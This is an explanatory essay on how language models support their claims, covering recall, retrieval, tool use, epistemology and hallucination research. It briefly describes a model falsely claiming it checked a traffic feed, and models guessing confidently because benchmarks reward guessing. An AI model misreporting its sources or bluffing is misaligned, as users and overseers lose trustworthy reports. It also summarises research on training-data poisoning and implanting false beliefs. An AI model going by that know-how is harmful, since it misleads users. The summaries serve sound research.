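# How language models ground their claims without perception

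## What it means for a language model's claim to be grounded

Epistemic grounding is the support that a claim has from evidence. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about what counts as support and where it has to come from. Large language models, the programs that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are an unusual case because their only input is text and, in many products, images and the output of other programs. Developers make a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts human writing well. People ask these chatbots about dates, doses, court rulings and train times, and the replies contain many claims about a world that the model does not perceive.

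Suppose a commuter asks a chatbot about a river crossing, and it replies, "The bridge is open today." The model may be relying on parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its trained weights alone, with no document or tool. In that case, nothing in the conversation bears on the bridge, but the training text described it many times as a working road. The reply may instead come from retrieval, in which software fetches a document and places it in the model's input. Here, the document is the city's page of road closures, which doesn't list the bridge. The model may also be relying on the commuter, who wrote a few lines earlier that a colleague drove across this morning. Or it may have queried a live traffic service, which returned a record, timestamped two minutes earlier, of vehicles crossing at normal speed.

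The sentence is the same and may be true in every case, but the reason to accept it differs. The model's recall cannot include anything about today. The city's page is only as current as its last update, the colleague may have meant another bridge, and the traffic record depends on a working sensor. A model may also write "I checked the traffic feed and the bridge is open" without having sent any query. This is fabrication, which means stating as found or observed something that no source, tool or input supplied.

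### How a model produces a sentence

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how language models are trained. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. The model encodes each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training compares this prediction with the actual next token in the text and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make that token more probable in that context and the others less. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. GPT-3 (2020) and PaLM (2022) each had more than a hundred billion weights and were trained on hundreds of billions of words.

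To answer a question, the finished model computes probabilities for the next token, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. Training on prediction rewards agreement with text, and no step checks that text against the things it describes. Developers then usually train the model further, often on human ratings of its replies, to make it more helpful, less harmful and more accurate. This makes accuracy a separate influence on the replies, though still through somebody's judgement of them.

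A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it answers, but its context can change from one answer to the next. The context is all the text and other input the model receives, including the developer's instructions, the conversation, retrieved documents and tool results. Information about events after training can reach a reply only through the context.

A tool call is text that the model generates in an agreed format, naming a road and a time, for example. A program around the model recognises the request, sends it to the traffic service and adds the response to the context, and the model then continues generating. The traffic record, the city's page and the commuter's remark all sit in one sequence of tokens. Labels may mark who supplied which part, but the labels are tokens too. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that many systems now combine models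 with retrieval, external memory and code execution, and they ask which part carries the content of an output: the base model, a planning module or the whole loop. A similar question arises about evidence, because attaching a traffic tool gives a model access to today's traffic that it lacks on its own.

### Meaning and support

"Grounding" has a second, older use in artificial intelligence, and the two are easy to confuse. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer program could have meaning in themselves, when the program manipulates them purely by their shapes and people supply the interpretation. His example is someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. This would be hard, but perhaps possible, for someone who already speaks another language. Cryptologists have done something similar with dead languages by drawing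 on their first language and their experience of the world. Someone learning Chinese as a first language would go from one meaningless string to another without ever reaching a meaning. Harnad proposed connecting the elementary symbols to the senses, so that the word "horse" would be linked to learned detectors that pick out horses from the shapes they cast on the retina.

Semantic grounding is the connection by which a word or an internal state comes to be about something in the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière restate Harnad's problem for systems that compute over vectors, and they separate five things that researchers have meant by "grounding". They take reference, the link between a representation and the thing it stands for, to be central. In the published version (2026), they argue that a model trained on text alone can have it, a conclusion that others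 dispute. Another of the five is "epistemic grounding", a link between expressions and a store of information, as in MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed blood infections by searching a base of medical rules. This is narrower than the support a claim has from evidence, which can also come from a user's remark or a sensor.

Whether a claim refers to something and whether it is well supported are separate questions. A local resident who has not left the house or read the news can guess that the bridge is open. The guess refers to the bridge but has almost no support. A lit sign at the bridgehead, switched by a sensor in the barrier, displays "OPEN". This gives a driver excellent evidence, even if the sign means nothing beyond what drivers read into it. So one can ask what supports a model's claim without first settling whether the model means anything by it, provided that people can interpret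 the sentence. Below, "grounding" without a qualifier means the epistemic kind.

Support also differs from truth. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a strict definition, under which a response is grounded when a fixed body of authorised evidence supports everything in it. A checker can apply that test without knowing the facts. It marks a correct answer as unsupported if the model drew it from its weights instead of the supplied documents, and it passes a false answer that follows from a faulty document. If the city forgot to list a closure, "the bridge is open today" is faithful to the page but wrong. The strict definition is useful for auditing a system that must keep to its documents. For other purposes it leaves out a lot, because it doesn't count training text as evidence and allows no degrees of support.

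### Having evidence and using it

A language model can have good evidence for a claim in its context without basing the claim on it. For example, a live traffic record in the context might show normal flow, but the model would have produced "the bridge is open today" whatever the record contained, because the training text described an open bridge so often.

Epistemologists distinguish propositional from doxastic justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, a person has propositional justification when she has good reason to believe something, and doxastic justification when she also believes it on the basis of that reason. The link between a belief and the reason that actually sustains it is called the basing relation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) illustrates it with a student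 who gives the right answer while ignoring the teacher's sound explanation. The student does not know the answer, because her belief is not based on the explanation. The same work argues that all outputs of language models lack proper basing, a strong thesis that needs evidence about how particular outputs arise.

The natural way to ask whether a model based a claim on evidence is causal: would the claim have changed if the evidence had? Attribution, which links a statement to a source said to support it, shows a reader where to look but does not answer this question. The source may not support the statement, and even if it does, the model may have produced the statement from recall rather than from the source.

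### The regress of reasons

Even if the model did use the traffic record, someone may ask why the record deserves trust, and then why the answer to that question does. This is the regress problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives from a principle with two clauses. To have justification for believing P on the basis of E, one needs justification for believing E and for believing that E makes P probable. If someone predicts that Fred will soon die because he has cancer, but the belief that he has cancer is only a hunch, the prediction fails the first clause. If someone predicts his death from a short "lifeline" on his palm, the line may really be there, but the prediction fails the second clause without justification for linking palm lines to lifespan. For the bridge, the record has to be genuine, and moving vehicles have to indicate an open road (they might be repair trucks).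 Many philosophers, including some foundationalists, think the second clause is too demanding for ordinary believers, but the first clause is enough to start the regress.

A chain of reasons must go on for ever, stop somewhere or return to its starting point. Sceptics argue that none of these can justify a claim, because an endless chain never finishes justifying it, any stopping point is arbitrary, and a circle assumes what it was supposed to support.

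Foundationalists hold that some chains of reasons stop at basic beliefs, which are justified without support from other beliefs, and that all other justified beliefs ultimately depend on these. "I have a headache" is a common example of a basic belief. Descartes is often read as requiring foundations that could not be mistaken, but few beliefs about matters of fact meet that standard except "I exist" and others closely related to it, and many later foundationalists require less. Infinitists, such as Peter Klein, accept that the chain is endless and deny that this is a problem, since a person can always have a further reason available.

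Coherentists reject the idea that justification runs along a chain of beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most hold that justification belongs to a whole system of beliefs and that each belief is justified by fitting in with the rest, and hardly any defend arguing in a circle. Otto Neurath compared the system to a ship that its crew must repair at sea, replacing defective parts one at a time while keeping it afloat. Laurence BonJour proposed that a system is more coherent if it is logically and probabilistically consistent, if many strong inferences connect its beliefs, and if it has few isolated groups of beliefs and few unexplained anomalies. As the entry points out, this list does not yet provide a measure of coherence, because it leaves open how to weigh the criteria against one another.

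Susan Haack, writing in Partisan Review (1995), thought that neither theory was adequate and proposed an intermediate one called "foundherentism". Her model for evidence is a crossword puzzle, in which the clues correspond to experience and the entries already filled in correspond to a person's background beliefs. An answer to 1-down deserves more confidence when it fits 2-across, as the University of Southampton's *Justification* explains, but nobody can solve the puzzle by writing in any words that fit the grid. In the bridge case, the traffic record would correspond to a clue, and whatever the model has absorbed about bridges and their closures would correspond to the filled-in entries. But Haack's clues stand for experience, and it is not obvious that a record in a context window can take that place.

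### What a believer must have in view

The rival theories of structure don't settle what justification can depend on. Internalists say it depends only on what lies within the believer's own perspective, such as experiences, memories and reasons the believer can find by reflecting. Externalists say facts outside that perspective can matter too. The best-known externalist theory is reliabilism, which says a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can tell that it does.

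Suppose that palm lines did predict lifespans, but nobody had any reason to think so. The Stanford entry on foundationalism calls it intuitive that a palm-reader would still lack justification, as internalists would expect. A reliabilist could disagree, because the method would in fact predict lifespans better than chance.

Reliabilism applies to language models with little adjustment. One can ask a model many questions about bridges, have it answer from recall, and count the true answers. The result depends on how one describes the process, since recall might be very reliable about which river a bridge crosses and nearly useless about this morning's closures. Internalism is harder to apply because one must decide what counts as "within" a model. It could be the context, the weights, or only the reasons the model can state when asked, and the choice can change whether a claim counts as grounded.

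### Degrees of support

So far support has been something that a claim has or lacks. Probability theory makes it a matter of degree. Write H for the hypothesis that the bridge is open and E for a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule in odds form is then:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The left side is the odds on H after the evidence. The right side is the odds before the evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false.

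Suppose the bridge closes on one day in five, so the odds that it is open start at 4 to 1. The traffic service shows normal flow 95 per cent of the time when the bridge is open and, because of stale data, 5 per cent of the time when it is closed. The likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19, so a report of normal flow raises the odds to 4 × 19 = 76 to 1, a probability of about 98.7 per cent. The city's page omits the bridge from its closures 99 per cent of the time when the bridge is open and, because staff update it late, 33 per cent of the time when it is closed. That ratio is 3, so the page on its own raises the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent. The traffic record supports the claim far more strongly than the page does, although the model's reply is worded the same in both cases.

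Multiplying by both ratios, which gives odds of 228 to 1, is valid only if the page and the traffic service err independently of each other. If the city fills its page from the same sensor the traffic service uses, the page adds little or nothing. The rule also determines only how far to move from the starting odds, which have to come from elsewhere. For a bridge that is closed four days in five, the same traffic record gives odds of only 4.75 to 1 that it is open, or about 83 per cent.

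Bayesians turn the rule into a norm for changing one's mind, called conditionalization. Someone who learns E should then be as confident in H as they previously were in H given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherentism treats one version of this view as a coherence theory, because its standard for degrees of belief is how well they fit together. They fail this standard if a bookmaker could offer the believer a series of bets that the believer considers fair individually but that together guarantee a loss.

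### "Belief", "evidence" and "knowledge" in a machine

Words such as "belief" come from talk about people, but they can be applied to a language model in a functional sense, to identify a state by what it does. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, define a model's belief in a proposition as high confidence in it. They add that the confidence must be high relative to alternatives, such as "open" as against "closed", because models give fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence. Evidence, in the same functional sense, is whatever in the training text or the context bears on whether a claim is true. These definitions don't settle whether models have minds. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some internal states of models represent things in the world, but they insist that this does not entail understanding or consciousness. Harnad's thermostat example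 is another reason for caution, since a thermostat can be described as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees" even though the rule appears nowhere inside it.

"Knowledge" is harder to define. Researchers have often counted a model as knowing a fact if it fills in a blank correctly, as in "The capital of Germany is __". Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may answer Berlin here but Hamburg when the wording changes. They took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a model. They also asked 105 people, about half philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, to rate their agreement with informal versions of the definitions from 1 to 5. The table counts 1 and 2 as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement.

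| Knowledge as | What a model must satisfy | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | The claim is true; the model is confident of it and of all that follows from it, and of nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | The claim is true, the model is confident of it, and some rationale for it is available | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
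| A basic notion that nothing else defines | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Intellectual virtue | The claim is true, the model is confident of it, and only truthfulness motivates that confidence | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Useful for prediction | The model probably meets the true-belief standard for the claim and for its relevant consequences | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

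A model can meet some of these definitions and fail others for the same fact. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model Meta released in 2024, whether platypuses are mammals. It answered yes, but also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Taken strictly, the last two answers contradict the first, so the model fails the true-belief definition. It meets the predictive definition because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always true, and the justified-belief definition because it gave a sound step-by-step explanation when asked.

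Neither the failure nor that last pass is strong evidence. A biology teacher might give the same three answers, meaning the one about mammals as a rule with exceptions, and no one is confident of everything that follows from their beliefs. The model gave its explanation in response to a separate prompt, so the explanation shows that the model could produce a justification, but not whether the original "yes" was based on it.

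The bridge example also shows a weakness in defining knowledge as justified true belief. The city's page lists the bridge as open only because nobody has updated it for a week, during which the bridge closed and reopened. A model that relies on the page makes a true claim based on a respectable source, but it is right by luck. Edmund Gettier raised cases like this against the definition in 1963. They are one reason some philosophers turned to intellectual virtue, which requires that believers reach the truth because of their good conduct and not by accident. The virtue definition was the most popular among the philosophers in the survey, but it is also among the hardest to test on a model, since Fierro and colleagues concede that it is still unclear how to identify an act of intellectual virtue in one.

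In the survey, 11 per cent of philosophers said that language models currently have knowledge and 54 per cent said that they do not; among computer scientists, 34 per cent said yes and 31 per cent no. When asked whether such models could have knowledge in theory, 24 per cent of philosophers and 55 per cent of computer scientists said yes. About 43 per cent of the philosophers answered neither yes nor no to this second question; they could instead say that they were undecided, that the question was too unclear, or that there was no fact of the matter. The respondents were volunteers, recruited mainly through mailing lists, and about 38 were computer scientists, so one person's answer moves that group's figure by more than two percentage points.

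## Claims that rest on training text

When a chatbot answers from recall, its evidence is text that shaped its weights during training but that it can no longer consult. Suppose a local history page contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931." Training on this sentence adjusts the weights so that "1931" becomes slightly more likely after "The bridge opened in". One adjustment has little effect, and adjustments for other text may undo it. If guidebooks, news stories and an encyclopedia also give the date, the adjustments accumulate. Because these texts state the fact in different words, the date also becomes likely after many other openings, including questions that appear nowhere in the training text.

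The weights contain no separate entry that a program could look up for the bridge. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a model holds such a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled its internal representation of the name, and then restored parts of the original computation to see which parts brought back "Seattle". Restoring certain middle layers at the last token of the name had a large effect, which suggests that much of the recall happens while the model processes the name. Fierro and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had studied how models memorise, but that to their knowledge nobody had identified components that hold knowledge in particular.

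A language model may produce a fact in response to one prompt but not another. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 per cent of the time, but only 33 per cent of the time when given the parent's name and asked for the child. They named this effect "the reversal curse". A database that stored the relation between the two people would answer both questions equally well.

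### What survives training

Training preserves whatever helps a model predict text. Grammar and spelling recur in almost every document, and many documents repeat facts such as the capitals of countries, so models rarely get these wrong. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can in principle learn from examples and apply to sums it has never seen.

The origin of a fact usually helps a model predict text much less than the fact itself does. A model can learn to continue sentences that begin "According to the council's minutes". But most pages that give 1931 as a bridge's opening date don't give a source, and a model can predict the date without any link to the minutes. When the model writes "The bridge opened in 1931", the reply normally doesn't show who recorded the date, when they did so or what they had seen. If asked for a source, the model generates one in the same way that it generated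 the date.

The number of times a claim appears in training text is a poor measure of the evidence for it. Fifty news stories may all copy one press release, in which case they count as only one source. Developers remove many duplicates from training text, but software that deletes identical passages will not catch a journalist's paraphrase. Repetition also favors old facts. If a bridge charged a toll for eighty years and dropped it recently, most of the text about the bridge will describe a toll.

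### Why rare facts lead to errors

Many facts appear in training text only once. An obituary may be the only document that gives a person's date of birth, and the notes of a town meeting may be the only record of what was decided there. In 2023 two computer scientists proved that a certain kind of model must make errors about such facts even if every sentence it trained on is true. They call these plausible falsehoods "hallucinations".

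The argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. The paper's example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model that helps people type on their phones should give "sandwich" a good probability after "tuna". But if the same model writes such sentences on its own, almost all of them will be false, because it invents the people and what they ate, even if the proportions are realistic.

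Suppose a body of training text contains 100 statements of people's birthdays. Eighty concern five celebrities, and the other 20 concern 20 people who appear once each. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the probability that the next such statement from the same sources will be about somebody new, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once, here 20 out of 100. A model that matches the statistics of its sources will therefore make about a fifth of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays it has not encountered. Nearly all of these statements will be false, because only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person.

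Calibration, in this proof, means that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text it learned from. Take all the statements that the model generates with a given probability. If the model is calibrated, those statements have that same probability, on average, in the source of the training text. This is different from saying "I'm 90 per cent sure" and being right nine times out of ten. Kalai and Vempala show that, with at least 99 per cent probability over possible training sets:

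hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact of the relevant kind. The third term is tiny when there are vastly more ways to be wrong than right, and the last term shrinks as the training set grows. The share of facts seen once does not necessarily shrink, because in many collections of text a roughly constant fraction of items appears only once, however large the collection becomes.

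This first proof left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added both. They began by asking DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (his birthday is in the autumn). Their version of the bound, for questions with a single correct answer chosen at random, is:

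error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate, s, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration. The paper's summary of the result is that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of them wrong. A base model is one trained only to predict text.

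That summary is slightly too strong for finite data. With s = 0.2 and 100 million examples, the formula gives about 18 per cent, less any miscalibration. With one million examples, it gives less than 8 per cent. The singleton rate is calculated over training examples, not people. In the 100 statements, 20 of the 25 people appear only once, so the rate is 20 out of 100, or 20 per cent.

### Generating and judging

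The 2025 work also explains errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. It compares writing a correct answer with judging whether a given answer is valid, which seems easier. Suppose a test consists half of valid statements and half of randomly chosen errors. Any language model can take this test if a statement counts as judged valid when the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on the test, minus corrections for miscalibration and for the ratio of valid statements to errors. Before these corrections, a model that misjudges 10 per cent of the test should produce errors at least about 20 per cent of the time.

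Rare facts are hard to judge because no pattern separates the true ones from the false ones. Other statements are hard for a particular model because of how it represents text. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, when there is only one. Models receive words as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters difficult to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason in steps, spelled the word out and gave the right answer without any extra evidence about the word.

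Fabricated references are harder to explain. They were among the best-known early failures of chatbots, and Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented court cases. But publications usually appear in many places, including authors' web pages, library catalogues and other papers' reference lists, so few are singletons and the bound gives little reason to expect models to invent them. Kalai and Vempala accept this and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since the weights have to encode much besides titles.

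*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) connects hallucination to the theory of filters, compact data structures that test whether an item belongs to a set. A filter that uses less memory than a full list of the set will sometimes accept an item outside the set. If weights hold facts in a similarly compressed form, a model could confuse a real title with an invented one even if the real one appeared many times in the training text. This would also explain why attaching a database of publications, a remedy that Kalai and Vempala mention, helps even when the database contains nothing beyond the training text.

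### How far the bound reaches

Several assumptions behind the bound make the model's task easier, such as that the training text contains no errors and that the world doesn't change, so Kalai and Vempala expect real models to do worse. The assumption that facts are arbitrary makes the task harder. If somebody eats the same lunch at the same place every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly predict next Tuesday's lunch. Kalai and Vempala allow for some predictability, but the bound becomes useless when facts are predictable enough.

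Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the framework's only notion of truth is membership of a source. If the source is Wikipedia, a statement counts as a fact when Wikipedia could contain it and as a hallucination otherwise, even if it is correct. This matters little for birthdays but a great deal when people use models to draw new conclusions, since a valid inference can go beyond everything in the source.

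Das and Srivastava's main result is that, under the same assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be facts, "innovation", the probability that a model produces something outside its training data, leads to hallucination with high probability whether or not the model is calibrated. Building a model whose probabilities do not match its sources is therefore not enough to escape the bound, and collecting more data does not by itself remove the problem. A model can avoid it by only repeating its training data, but then it cannot produce anything new.

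Experiments support the link between rare facts and errors, at least in small, controlled settings. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports simulations that varied the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. The hallucination rate rose roughly in line with that share. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the total, made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved their hallucinations, with the greatest effect where many facts appeared only once. This fits the theory, which allows errors to fall when miscalibration rises. It also suggests that deliberate repetition can be useful, although developers try to remove duplicates.

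*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* claims that a different kind of obstacle comes from the structure of the problem rather than from gaps in the data, and notes that one can occur without the other. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable in general. A program with a calculator and a list of questions and answers could answer what those cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very poorly. Their theorem therefore applies to base models, and the chatbots that people use have had further training.

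### Training and scoring after the base model

Further training can teach a model to say "I don't know" when a base model would continue with a plausible date. This usually costs some calibration. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions showed good calibration before reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards preferred answers, and worse calibration afterwards. (These tests measured confidence in options A to D, not the calibration of free text that the theorem uses.)

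Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to how models are scored. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

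In a later version published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how scoring affects the choice between systems. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and four leading models of the time. They compared a model's ordinary answers with those from a simple check, in which the model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed and abstained if they did not. The published accuracy and net scores, where the net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, give these results:

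| Model | Correct, ordinary | Correct, with check | Wrong, ordinary | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check made every model more reliable but less accurate, so a developer who chose systems by accuracy would reject it. For GPT-5, it reduced wrong answers by about 30 percentage points and right answers by 7. Most people looking up a dose or a date would presumably accept that tradeoff.

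The authors suggest printing the scoring rule in each question. For example, a question could tell the model that abstaining earns 75 per cent of the credit for a correct answer. Guessing is then better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 75 per cent. When they did this, models abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose, and the check improved scores under every rule. When abstaining earned nothing, they replaced the check with one that picked the better of two answers. The models still guessed too much. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four models scored lower without the check than they would have by answering nothing.

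The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing. It is weaker evidence that scores are the main reason chatbots still hallucinate, because it did not involve training models under different scoring rules. Developers also have other reasons to want confident answers. For example, some users dislike being told that a chatbot doesn't know.

### Do models weigh their sources?

Training on prediction rewards a language model for matching its training text, whether that text comes from a land registry or an anonymous comment, although a careful reader would trust the registry more. Developers can filter out poor sources or show the model good ones more often, but they do so using their own judgment of the sources.

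A poor source can have a large effect when it covers a narrow subject. *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Alber and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing 0.001 per cent of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation made the model more likely to repeat medical errors. Models also reproduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories from ordinary web text. According to Kalai and colleagues, later training reduces some of these errors.

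Models can still learn indirectly which sources to rely on if some feature of a text predicts how useful it will be. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources*, tested this with invented names. Their training data contained statements that a made-up name stood for some famous person, along with questions and answers about the same name. One random string of characters marked statements that agreed with the answers, and another marked statements that did not. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names, without answers to confirm them. The model made more use of the new statements marked with the first string.

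So a model can learn to treat a mark as a sign of reliability and learn more from text that carries it. The experiment deliberately paired a clear mark with useful text. On the web, the signs of a reliable source are less consistent, and a false page can have the same layout and tone as a true one. Relying on such signs is also very different from weighing evidence as a historian would, by asking whether the writer was there and whether they had a reason to lie.

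### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can test what training text does by adding claims they know are false. The simplest measure of success is whether the model repeats the claim. Fierro and colleagues describe a stricter measure, which is whether the model's related answers change too. If an edit makes a model say that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for a different team, the model should also change its answers about which league he plays in and which country he lives in. If only the answer about his team changes, the model has learned the claim but few of its consequences.

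*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) compared several ways to implant false claims in a language model. One was to edit particular weights directly. Another was to have a language model write many documents that treat the claim as true, such as articles and textbook passages, and then train the target model on them. The researchers tested whether the claim affected answers to related questions several steps away, whether the model kept to it when challenged, and whether the model's internal states resembled those for facts learned in the ordinary way. Direct editing tended to produce shallow results. Training on synthetic documents often produced claims that behaved much like real knowledge, although claims that contradicted basic facts about the world were often fragile and had distinguishable internal states.

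These results weaken the case for judging a recalled claim by how firmly a model holds it. The implanted claims had no basis in fact, yet many passed tests of how firmly the model held them and how well they fit its other answers. The failures are more encouraging, because they suggest that a large body of existing text can prevent a conflicting claim from being implanted. But this protects well-documented facts much better than obscure ones, since a false date for a minor bridge, for example, would contradict very little.

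Adding true facts late in training can also cause problems. Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that training a finished model on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. Text that corrects a falsehood is another problem. A page that says "It is a myth that the bridge opened in 1925" trains the model to produce "1925" after a warning, but a user's question usually doesn't contain that warning.

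### Tracing a claim to its training text

If the training text is available, one can search it for the documents behind a claim. Fierro and colleagues list this as one way to justify what a model says, along with step-by-step reasoning and citations. They add that researchers have not settled which of these methods are valid.

The ideal test would be to remove a document, train the model again and see whether the claim changes. For a large model this is far too expensive to do for every document. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the answer without retraining. They ask how the probability of a claim would change if one training document had counted slightly more:

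influence of document d on claim c ≈ g(c)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(c) and g(d) are lists of numbers showing which small changes to the weights would make the claim and the document more probable. H describes how the training loss curves as the weights change, and its inverse, H⁻¹, converts extra emphasis on the document into an estimated change in the weights. If that change also makes the claim more probable, the influence is positive. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) applied an approximation of this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Influence fell to almost nothing when a document's key phrases came in the opposite order from the prompt's, which fits the difficulty models have with reversed questions.

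Text matching is much simpler. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which searches the training text of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match parts of a model's reply word for word. That text is public and runs to trillions of tokens, but the search takes only seconds. A user who sees "The bridge opened in 1931" in a reply can open the matching documents and judge whether they are reliable.

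A match between a model's claim and a training document proves that the words were in the training text, but not that the document is true or that the model would have answered differently without it, since a hundred paraphrases may have had more effect. Short matches can also mislead. "Was born on 3 July" will match many documents, none of which has to mention the person in question, so every phrase in a false claim about a birthday can have a match. A claim without a match isn't necessarily invented, because the model may have learned it from text that worded it differently. Influence functions come closer to measuring cause, but their results are estimates, and a document can influence a claim through shared style or format rather than by supporting it.

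### Checking claims from recall

A model's internal states carry some information about whether a claim is true, even when the model has no document to consult. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) studied how well this information can be used to check claims from any source, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris." The checker receives only the claim, with no access to the web or a database, and must return a score between 0 and 1.

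One way to judge whether a claim is true is to use the probability that the model gives to its words, but a true sentence may be improbable because it is oddly phrased or about an unusual subject. Another is to train a small classifier on the numbers that the model computes while it processes the claim. Vazhentsev and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple classifiers separated true from false statements with 60 to 80 per cent accuracy, where guessing on an even mix would give 50 per cent. These classifiers often did worse on subjects that they had not been trained on.

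The new study compared 18 methods on nine datasets with three models. The datasets included claims about obscure subjects, claims in 25 languages, and claims taken from longer pieces of generated text. Methods that used internal states generally did better than those that used output probabilities. The study's method, INTRA, had the best average. It combines the internal states for all the tokens in a claim, estimates the claim's truth separately at each of the model's middle layers, and learns how much weight to give each estimate.

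This shows that models can contain usable information about whether a claim is true, even when that information does not reach their replies. Earlier evidence also suggests that a model may represent the correct answer internally while it writes a wrong one. But the classifier has to learn from claims already marked true or false, and a larger language model did part of the marking for some of the datasets. The classifier also cannot recover facts missing from the weights, such as a person's birthday if the only evidence for it was an obituary that left no lasting trace there.

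## Claims that rest on documents and statements in the prompt

Unlike what a model recalls from training, text in the prompt can be newer than the training data, and a reader can check a claim against it. In retrieval-augmented generation, the usual method for answering from documents, search software ranks passages from the web or a private collection and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Some software ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and some turns the question and the passages into vectors and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Both methods select for relevance rather than truth, so they can return a joke. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) cites headlines about Google's AI summaries telling people to put glue on their pizza, presumably because the search had returned a satirical or mistaken page.

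When a passage in the prompt agrees with what the model recalls from training, the agreement may add little evidence, because the model may have trained on the same page. When the two disagree, the model can either follow one of them or report the disagreement.

### How a passage competes with recall

Researchers study conflicts between the prompt and what a model recalls by putting a false statement in the prompt. For example, they tell a model that the capital of Poland is London and then ask it what the capital is. The answer shows whether the model relied on the prompt ("London") or on recall ("Warsaw").

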